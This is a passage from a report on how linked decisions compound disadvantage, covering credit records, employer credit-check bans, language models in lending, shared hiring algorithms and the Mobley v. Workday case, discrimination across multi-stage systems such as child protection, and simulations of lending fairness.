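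Debt itself may also affect employment more than the record of it does. An earlier study by two of the same economists found that Chapter 13 protection, which cancels debts and stops garnishment, raised employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years, a far larger effect than deleting the flag had. If an agency has wrongly garnished someone's wages, it should both stop the garnishment and correct their credit file, but stopping the garnishment probably helps their employment more.

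Corbae and Glover, in *Employer Credit Checks*, model a possible trap in which someone with bad credit can't find work and can't repair their credit without a job. In their model, a default costs a worker the equivalent of 2.3% of wages a month. This result depends on their assumption that people who repay their debts also tend to be more productive, which is hard to reconcile with the American evidence on old bankruptcies.

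### Bans on employer credit checks

Several American states have tried to break this link by restricting employers' use of credit reports. Friedberg and colleagues estimated that, after a ban, unemployed people who had recently been unable to pay for essentials found jobs at a rate about 28% higher than similar people in states without one. For someone facing a typical 26 weeks of unemployment, that means finding work about seven weeks sooner and earning an extra $3,700. The improvement appeared only among people looking for the kinds of jobs the bans covered.

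*No More Credit Score*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But total employment did not clearly rise, so some of these jobs may otherwise have gone to other applicants. Employers also began asking for more education and experience, and people with somewhat higher scores, workers under 22 and black workers did relatively worse.

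Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that bans on employer credit checks cut black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary job losses among newly hired black workers by 4 points. This seems surprising because black Americans have lower credit scores on average. Their explanation is that employers' other tools, such as interviews, are less reliable for black applicants, with about 60% more random error, so a good credit report can help black applicants more than others.

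A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The random error in an interview has a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for black applicants, while the error in a credit report has a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. A white applicant and a black applicant each score 2 on both the interview and the credit report. A rational employer gives less weight to the black applicant's interview score because it contains more random error.

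| Employer's estimate of ability | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Interview and credit report | 1.33 | 1.16 |

If the employer hires anyone with an estimate above 0.8, it hires both applicants when it can see their credit reports, but only the white applicant after a ban. A black applicant with bad credit could still gain from the ban, so these findings are compatible with Friedberg and colleagues' results.

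The evidence on bans is weaker than the evidence on expiring flags. Most states passed their bans around the Great Recession, when job markets were changing for many other reasons. Dobbie and colleagues found that the bans had no significant effect on people with bankruptcy flags.

New York's statewide ban on employers' use of credit reports, which has some exemptions, took effect on 18 April 2026. Reed Smith counts New York as the eleventh state with such a ban (*New York State limits employers' use of credit reports in employment decisions*). A state agency must report within two years on how employers use the exemptions, according to Proskauer's *New York State to Restrict Use of Consumer Credit Information in Hiring*. That report could usefully include job-finding rates by race, given Bartik and Nelson's results.

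### A refused home and a lower score

The experiments cover one deleted mark at a time. Humber, Pappoe and Pantoja-Benavides (2026) interviewed people of colour who believed that AI had affected their search for jobs, loans or housing, and their study is a better source for a whole chain of events. It appears in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US coalition, published in June.

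In its *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* summary of the interviews, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that some interviewees took on credit card debt after a landlord refused them, and that the debt lowered their credit scores, which made later applications harder. One person described waiting about a month for the first paycheck from a new job while hotel costs mounted. Another found a home only after speaking to property managers who were willing to consider more than a credit score.

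Interviews like these can reveal costs that institutions don't record. A landlord's files won't show a refused applicant's hotel bill, and a card company won't know why the applicant's balance rose. An assessor could use the interviews to decide what to measure.

These interviews, like the Dutch ones, can't show how common such chains are, because the researchers chose people who already thought AI had affected them. They also can't show that AI caused the refusals. Most interviewees didn't know at the time whether AI was involved, and a human landlord using the same credit report might have refused them too.

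The coalition's handout, *AI & the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026), goes further and claims that "a single negative marker cascades across all domains". The bankruptcy study provides a counterexample, since the flag greatly restricted people's borrowing but barely affected their employment.

The study's executive summary takes a more cautious position on what should go into a credit file. Reporting rent payments to the bureaus could help tenants who always pay on time, but a single late payment could stop someone from finding another home. The summary favors letting lenders see applicants' bank transactions with their consent, because this adds nothing permanent to the file. That would let people with thin credit records borrow without giving future landlords a new reason to refuse them.

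### Language models as loan officers

AI models now "advertise, offer, approve, and price credit", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Much of the recent research on language models in lending uses test applications, so it shows how the models can behave but not how often lenders use them to make decisions.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested a language model on mortgage applications with typically black or typically white names. At each credit score, the model approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence, so it would pass a standard fairness test. The paper argues that bias can remain inside a model whose decisions look fair.

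*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates a loan process in which AI agents acting as a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower's advocate assess the applicant before an underwriting review. Signs of a prestigious education changed the agents' intermediate scores, even though approval rates differed little. If a lender kept those scores and used them later, for example to set a credit limit, the difference could still affect the applicant.

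The format used to turn an applicant's data into text also affects a model's loan predictions. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the US, and found that some formats made the predictions more accurate but widened the gaps between groups. A lender that changes the format after its fairness test therefore needs to test again.

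These studies all concern loan decisions. In debt collection, an agent might choose whom to contact, what repayment plan to offer and when to report a debt to a credit bureau. Reporting a debt deserves particular attention because it creates a record that other lenders and landlords will use for years.

### Unequal effects and reasons for refusal

American lenders now face less legal pressure to check whether their practices have unequal effects. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the rule took effect on 21 July. For decades the Act's regulations had recognised that a neutral-looking practice could break the law if it hurt a protected group without adequate justification. The bureau now holds that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy for a trait such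 as race.

The Act also protects people who receive public assistance. Suppose a model marks down applicants with irregular income, and many of them have it because a benefit office keeps stopping their payments by mistake. They might have had a claim based on the model's effects under the old rule, but they would need evidence of intent under the new one.

Fair housing groups and others have sued to overturn the rule, but they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Claims about unequal effects remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. Lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused, whether a person or a model made the decision.

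The EU bans indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services, including loans, unless the lender can justify it. Its Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on the score. The ruling matters for cascades because it gives people rights against the bureau as well as the lender. A new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

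A list of reasons helps people find mistakes, but it usually covers only what is in the credit report, not what caused it. For the woman with the lost payslip, the stated reason would be a missed card payment, with no mention of the payslip.

### What equal approval rates leave out

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests a lending agent that makes approval decisions and assigns each applicant one of five interest rate tiers. In one version, the agent can ask for another piece of information before deciding. In an invented example, a lender's agent approves 60% of applicants from each of two groups but puts group B in a higher interest rate tier.

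| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
| Annual interest rate | 12% | 18% |
| Monthly payment on $10,000 over three years | $332 | $362 |
| Borrowers who later miss a payment | 30 | 48 |

Approval rates are equal (a ratio of 1.00), but each borrower in group B pays about $1,060 more over the three years, and 18 more of them end up with a bad mark that landlords can see.

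The approval rate also leaves out people who gave up if the lender counts only completed applications. Suppose another 200 people in group B abandoned their applications when the agent asked for an extra document. Including them would lower group B's approval rate to 50%.

The higher interest rate may not have caused all 18 extra missed payments. Group B might already have been in a weaker financial position, which could be why the agent charged them more. To find out, the lender could compare borrowers just above and just below the cutoff between two pricing tiers. Their finances would be almost the same but their interest rates would differ, so a jump in missed payments at the cutoff would be good evidence that the higher rate was damaging people's credit.

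## Hiring software used by many employers

A bad credit record can reach several employers because they all look at the same file. Employers that share no information may still all reject the same applicant if they buy their screening tool from the same vendor and it scores that applicant badly.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for job after job without success, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently detected his mental health condition and given him lower scores because of it.

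### Measuring refusal everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure outcome homogenization, the refusal of the same people everywhere, with a ratio:

homogenization = share of applicants whom every employer rejects ÷ share expected if rejections were independent

The expected share is the product of the employers' rejection rates. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that rejections fall on the same people more often than they would by chance. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects half of them.

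| Overlap between rejections | Each employer's rejection rate | Rejected by all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 125 (12.5%) | 1 |
| Partly shared | 50% | 250 (25%) | 2 |
| Identical | 50% | 500 (50%) | 4 |

Since each employer's own rejection rate is 50% in all three cases, an assessor has to match applicants across employers to tell them apart.

The ratio can be misleading when employers reject most applicants. If three employers each reject 90%, all three will reject 72.9% of applicants if their decisions are independent and 90% if their decisions are identical, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.23 (90/72.9). An assessor should therefore report the share of people rejected everywhere as well as the ratio. A high ratio also doesn't prove unfairness, since every law firm should reject an applicant for a lawyer's job who has not passed the bar exam.

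The 2022 paper also reports tests of whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. On three datasets used in fairness research, models that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a simple final layer on top of the foundation model led to more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model.

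Competing vendors of résumé-screening software may have built their products on the same language model. Applicants may therefore get less of a second chance than it seems when employers buy from different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, addresses this problem.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

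Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics did not recommend applicants who scored below 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so an applicant without a recommendation probably had little chance of reaching a human recruiter.

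The same applicant could fail repeatedly in two ways. Sometimes different employers used the same model, which gave the applicant an identical score each time. The researchers found 42 models shared this way, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, employers used different models that drew on the same games. The vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant in later applications during that period.

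The table compares the researchers' results with a rough calculation in which each position independently rejects half of its applicants.

| Positions applied to | Rejected for all of them | Rough expectation if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.1% |

The researchers' own baseline uses the actual rejection rate at each position, and the observed figure was above it for every number of applications.

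They also looked at an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which used a mixture of screening methods. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may come from centralised screening.

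That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would fail more often even if every employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted success at work, so although the overlap is real, nobody knows how much of it consists of mistakes.

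To find out whether rejected applicants could succeed by applying elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 applicants with usable results passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring their risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

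The study also found racial gaps that disappear in pooled figures. Among applicants who gave their race, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data failed the rule for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About 26% of applications from black applicants went to those positions. Auditors need to analyze the vendor's records by position to find such gaps, and across clients to find applicants who are rejected repeatedly.

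### From repeated refusal to long unemployment

Bommasani and colleagues did not follow applicants into work or unemployment, so the study ends before most of the downstream harm would begin. They cite other research showing that long unemployment can use up savings and damage people's health. They also note that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work.

Longer unemployment may also make the next employer less likely to offer an interview. As evidence, the researchers cite a field experiment by Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) and work by Farber and colleagues (2019). In experiments of this type, economists send employers invented résumés that are alike except for the time out of work, then count the replies. This separates employers' reactions to unemployment from other differences between people who find work quickly and people who don't.

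In an invented example, a woman sends one application a week and has a 10% chance of an interview each time. Her chance of getting no interviews in six months is 6%. If half the employers use a tool that always rejects her, her weekly chance of an interview falls to 5%, and her chance of getting none in six months rises to 26%. If employers then start to worry about the gap on her résumé, she will do worse even with those that never bought the tool, and their decisions will look unrelated to the tool.

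Researchers could test for this effect by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, as with the loan pricing tiers. They would link a vendor's scores to employment records and see whether people who scored 0.49 spent longer out of work than people who scored 0.51. One near miss might make little difference to a person who applies widely, so people who scored close to the cutoff for several jobs would be the most informative.

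### How a more accurate tool can produce worse results

Employers that accept some homogenization in the hope of better hires can end up worse off. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that this can happen when employers competing for the same people share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

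Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. Each firm's recruiters pick the outstanding applicant 60% of the time, and the two firms' mistakes are independent. A screening tool ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. The table gives a firm's approximate chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

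| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 42% | 39% |
| Firm uses the tool | 49% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 84% to 80%, because a shared tool tends to overlook the same person twice, whereas one firm's recruiters may notice someone the other's missed.

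This result depends on the numbers. If the tool put the best applicant in its top two 90% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. The example shows only that testing the tool against one firm's recruiters is not enough to tell whether every firm should use it.

### Varied or partly random selection

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) argues that no set of algorithms should severely limit people's access to opportunity. It builds on legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people have to get through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it is closer to an absolute bar. Its severity doesn't depend on whether it is justified.

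Jain and colleagues use the example of a society in which warriors get all the rewards and everyone takes a single test at 16 to become one. Even if the test were fair and all children had the same training, someone with a talent for writing or a craft could not earn rewards with it. They conclude that people need several routes to a good life and several ways of showing what they can do, as well as an equal chance at each test.

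By this standard, pymetrics was a strict bottleneck for any one job but not an especially pervasive one, since even the least successful person in the simulation passed about 11% of the models. A vendor with more clients and less varied models would be a greater concern. The number of vendors is a poor measure of this risk, because one vendor's models may disagree about whom to reject, while different vendors' models may reject the same people.

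Employers could also make selection partly random. For example, an employer could have recruiters read a random tenth of the applications its tool rejects. For the average pymetrics position, that would be about 100 extra applications. If ten employers did this, a person rejected by all their tools would have a 65% chance of having at least one employer read their application. Each employer would also learn whether its tool was rejecting good people, which it can't learn by hiring only those the tool recommends. Employers could exclude people who lack an essential qualification from the random sample.

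The main objection to random selection is that it does not create jobs. If six people compete for three vacancies, three will miss out however employers choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore examines which candidates end up with jobs, as well as which ones the software screens out. Employers using the same ranking can't all hire the same favourites, so some will have to go further down the list. But this helps the people the tool rejected only if employers look at them again. Varied selection can change who misses out from one round to the next, so that the same three people do not lose every time. This benefit is largest when the tool's scores contain a lot of error. If the tool is very accurate, random selection mostly takes chances away from better applicants.

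Another objection is that human recruiters may be worse. The 2022 paper cites a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. People discriminate too, then, but the bias varies enough between firms that an applicant may do better at another one. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but also one in which recruiters advised by an algorithm discriminated more than recruiters alone.

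A shared tool is also easier to examine, at least in principle. Researchers could run the same 939 people through 495 models, but they could never have 495 recruiters assess them all under identical conditions. A vendor that found a fault could also correct it for every client at once. These advantages depend on outsiders being able to test the tool, which has been a major dispute in the leading American lawsuit over hiring software.

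### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using its screening tools and that the companies rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the decisions. No court has found that the tools discriminate.

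A hundred rejections can't show that software was responsible. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers. If every application had that average chance of success, about 8%, only one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. But if only 1% of applications for some kind of job succeed, 37% of people who applied for 100 such jobs would be rejected every time.

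The rulings so far mostly concern who can sue and what evidence they can get.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants can sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools |
| May 2025 | People aged 40 and over can join the age claim as a group, for now |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law lets job applicants challenge practices with unequal effects |
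| May 2026 | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law can go ahead |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal the age ruling mid-case, and does not possess its customers' applicant data |

The first ruling distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet makes the decision itself, so the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools do more because they recommend some applicants and reject others.

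The May 2025 ruling supports the argument that a shared tool is easier to test. Workday had objected that its customers choose which features to use and that the effects could vary by customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats one system's overall effect on older applicants as a common question, which statistics can address even if some employers show no disparity. Workday also warned that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue. The judge replied that the scale of alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age law does not protect applicants in this way (HR Dive, 2026).

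Getting the data has been harder. In August 2025 the judge accepted that disclosing Workday's full customer list could harm the company, and ordered it to give a list of employers to an administrator instead, according to HR Dive. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday for applicants' data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs could not obtain the data through Workday because they had not shown that it controlled the data.

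This leaves the plaintiffs with the same problem as an outside assessor. Each employer holds only its own part of an applicant's history, and the company whose software they share does not have to combine the parts. Customers' privacy is a legitimate reason to restrict access, but repeated rejection can be measured without names. A court or regulator could have an independent researcher link the records under coded identities and publish only totals.

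In June the judge allowed the California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law the company can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal on the age claim before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

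The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

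Employers without the feature are a useful comparison group, and similar results at employers with and without it would count against the plaintiffs. Applicants' own accounts are weak evidence because most applications fail with or without the feature. A better test would compare interview rates by age for similar jobs at both groups of employers, before and after the first group switched the feature on. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

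In a separate California lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI collected applicants' personal information from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, and used it to rank their "likelihood of success", HR Dive reported in March 2026. If that is true, a mistake in one person's profile could lower their ranking with several employers, and they would not know there was anything to correct.

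## Measuring unequal treatment across linked decisions

The pymetrics study found that the same applicants kept failing, but it could not measure how much of a gap at one employer came from earlier employers' decisions. To study this, some economists and computer scientists send out invented applications or use systems that assign cases to staff more or less at random, while others simulate long runs of decisions. One team ran a randomised trial of an algorithm in child protection and used hospital records to track what happened to the children.

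### Identical files and unequal files

An employer that treats identical résumés identically can still hire fewer black applicants, if earlier employers gave them less chance to gain experience. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to separate the two problems. They define direct discrimination as treating people from two groups differently when their files are the same. Systemic discrimination arises when the files themselves differ because of direct discrimination somewhere else. For people who started out equally qualified:

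total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

In this invented example, equally qualified people apply for a first job and later for a second one.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Get experience from a first job | 60% | 40% |
| Second employer hires, with experience | 50% | 45% |
| Second employer hires, without experience | 30% | 20% |
| Second employer hires, overall | 42% | 30% |

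Total discrimination at the second employer is 12 percentage points. If 60% of both groups had experience, the employer would hire 42% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants, so 7 of those points are direct discrimination. The remaining 5 points are systemic, because they come from black applicants' lower chance of getting the first job. If 40% of both groups had experience instead, the split would be 8 points direct and 4 systemic. Neither version is more correct, so researchers can report both or take the average.

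An auditor who sent the second employer only experienced applicants would find a gap of 5 points and miss the other 7.

Discrimination can also be entirely systemic. An earlier draft by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) illustrates this with the US Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power. Duke Power required a high school diploma for internal transfers and applied the rule to everyone. But discrimination in schools had left fewer black employees with diplomas, and the Court found that the requirement was unrelated to ability to do the jobs.

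The size of the total depends on where the researcher starts counting. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether a doctor recommends cancer screening equally for black and white patients. The first gives the doctor identical files and finds a slight bias against white patients. The second has patients tell a nurse identical histories and finds a slight bias against black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds a much larger gap, because black patients are less likely to know their family history. All three are correct, because each measures from a different starting point. A benefit office could test whether its caseworkers were fair by starting from the file, but to test whether the whole office was fair, it would have to start from a claimant's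 first contact.

### Invented applicants with and without experience

Bohren and colleagues tested the method on real employers by sending about 1,000 invented applications to firms in the automotive industry. They varied the applicant's name and whether the résumé listed a previous job.

| Résumé | Callbacks, white name | Callbacks, black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
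| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Employers discriminated much more against black applicants without experience, who therefore had more trouble getting the experience that would have protected them.

How much this matters later depends on how many jobs there are. Hiring managers told the researchers that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. Each application therefore has roughly a 14% chance of producing a job for a white applicant and a 7% chance for a black one. If applications succeed or fail independently, the gap in who gets experience looks like this:

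| Local openings | White applicants who get a job | Black applicants who get a job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The median area in the study had eight openings. Bohren and colleagues calculate that, at that level, total discrimination in the second round of hiring was nearly double the direct discrimination.

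The "nearly double" figure is less certain than the callback rates. No applicant went through both rounds, so the researchers calculated the total from callbacks, job listings and managers' estimates. The difference between the 12-point gap and the 4-point gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also chose the automotive industry because an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps there, so gaps in other industries may well be smaller.

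Their other experiment concerned recommendation letters, which vary in too many ways for researchers to test each difference separately. They had a language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The men's letters emphasized independence and leadership more. For example, the model wrote that a man had "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman had "reliably developed and maintained" software. The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates for science and engineering jobs.

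| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a man's letter, woman with the same letter | Direct | No significant gap |
| Woman with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Systemic | Woman's letter lowered the hiring rating by 27% of a standard deviation |
| Man with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Total | Woman rated 29% of a standard deviation lower |

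Managers also proposed wages 21% higher for men with men's letters than for women with women's letters. If one of their companies had tested its managers with identical letters, the test would have found no problem and given the company no reason to look at the software that wrote the letters.

### From a hotline call to foster care

Economists can't study child protection decisions with fictitious applicants, so they have to use real cases. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) examined a process in Michigan in which two people decide in turn. When someone calls the state's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation, and opens one for about 60% of calls. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to seek a foster care placement. About 2% of all calls lead to a placement.

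The researchers wanted to compare black and white children who faced the same risk at home. They measured risk by whether a child who stayed at home would be investigated again within six months. Nobody can observe this for a child placed in foster care.

Michigan's way of assigning cases makes it possible to estimate the risk children would face if they all stayed at home. The phone system sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, so screeners on the same shift get similar calls. Nearly all the children on some screeners' calls stay at home, so what happens to them is a good guide to the risk for children in general. By extending this pattern to a hypothetical screener with no foster care placements, the researchers estimated that 12.9% of black children and 14.1% of white children would face another investigation if they stayed at home. They did the same for investigators,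 most of whom take cases in rotation.

| Decision | How much more often it happens to black children at equal risk | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Screener opens an investigation | 5 points | 8% |
| Investigator places an investigated child | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Call ends in foster care | 1.1 points | 55% |

To divide the final gap between the two stages, they used a formula like this:

placement gap = (screener gap × share of investigated children placed) + (investigator gap × share of calls investigated)

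A rough calculation uses the 3% of investigated white children who are placed and the 63% of calls about black children that lead to an investigation. The screeners' contribution is 5 × 0.03, or 0.15 points, and the investigators' is 1.7 × 0.63, or about 1.07 points. Screeners account for about 12% of the total. If we instead use black children's placement rate and white children's investigation rate, their share is about 18%. Baron and colleagues did the calculation separately for children who would and would not face another investigation, and put the screeners' share at 13–19%.

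The screeners' gap is about three times as large as the investigators' in percentage points, but it contributes much less to placements because few investigations end in one. For every 10,000 calls about black children, a 5-point screening gap leads to 500 extra investigations, compared with about 110 extra placements. An assessment that counted only placements would miss most of the affected families.

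Baron, Doyle and colleagues' follow-up study, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, found that earlier discrimination in call screening also affects policies that use algorithmic recommendations to equalise placements, so an agency can't assume that correcting the last decision will correct the final result. The study also found that investigators misrecorded the race of 8–9% of children, which hid about a quarter of the disparity in placement decisions.

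### Whether the higher rate is a harm

These figures measure unequal treatment, but determining whom it hurts requires further evidence. The placement gap was mostly among children who would have been investigated again if left at home. In that group, 8.5% of calls about black children ended in foster care, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. Among the other children, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

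Earlier research in Michigan, which Baron and colleagues cite, found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later criminal convictions among children in borderline cases. If foster care does help these children, the state may be failing to protect some white children who need it. Baron and colleagues roughly estimate that lowering black children's placement rate to match white children's could widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%. Their estimate leaves out how much parents value keeping their children. The Michigan finding also may not apply elsewhere. The Dutch families whose children went into care were often in crisis because of a debt, and clearing it might have helped them more than any placement.

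The measure of risk has a weakness too. If teachers or doctors report black families more readily, black children will face more new investigations even when they are equally safe. Their measured risk would then be too high, and the study's estimate of discrimination would be too low.

The method also assumes that screeners and investigators affect a child's later risk only through placement. An investigator who frightened parents into changing their behaviour, or connected them with useful help, would violate that assumption. When the researchers allowed for such effects, they still found an investigator gap of between 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the assumption holding exactly.

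### Simulating decisions that nobody has made yet

Neither approach is much use for a system that doesn't exist yet. A pilot can take years to reveal long-term effects, which is one reason computer scientists turn to simulations.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models what happens to people's credit scores after a bank decides who gets a loan. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses points. The paper compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also follow a fairness rule. One rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Another requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

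In an invented example, a disadvantaged group is split into four equal-sized bands, whose chances of repaying a loan are 90%, 70%, 50% and 40%. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting subtracts 100. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Average score change if refusal costs nothing | Average score change if refusal costs 30 points |
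|---|---|---|
| 25% | +8.75 | −13.75 |
| 50% | +10 | −5 |
| 75% | +3.75 | −3.75 |
| 100% | −6.25 | −6.25 |

Suppose the bank makes money only on people at least 80% likely to repay, so it would lend to 25% of the group. If being refused a loan doesn't lower a person's score, a fairness rule that raises the share to 50% helps the group. A rule that raises it to 75% helps the group less than the bank's profit-maximising choice would, and lending to everyone lowers the group's average score.

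In essence, Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or reduce it. A profit-maximising bank never reduces the average score, provided that every loan profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. Fairness rules do better if the bank has been underestimating the group, because the extra borrowers are then more likely to repay than the bank thinks.

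Their main model assumes that a refused applicant's score stays the same. They say this is roughly true for credit scores, since a refusal lowers the score much less than a default does. It would be a poor assumption for someone who needed the loan to keep a home. The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If a refusal lowers the score by 30 points, lending to 75% of the group becomes the best option, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

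The results also depend on how a model updates scores. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) describes a similar model by Williams and Kolter with a slightly different update rule, in which unconstrained lending can increase inequality and fairness rules can sometimes bring the groups together. Zhang and Hosoi themselves model mortgage lending, and examine what happens when policymakers change the penalty for paying late as well as who gets approved. In some conditions, no single approval threshold for both groups can narrow the gap without making the better-off group worse off, but reducing the penalty can help. In the example above, halving the penalty for default to 50 points would raise the 75% row from +3.75 to +15 (if being refused doesn't lower a score).

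### Ten months in 10,000 simulated households

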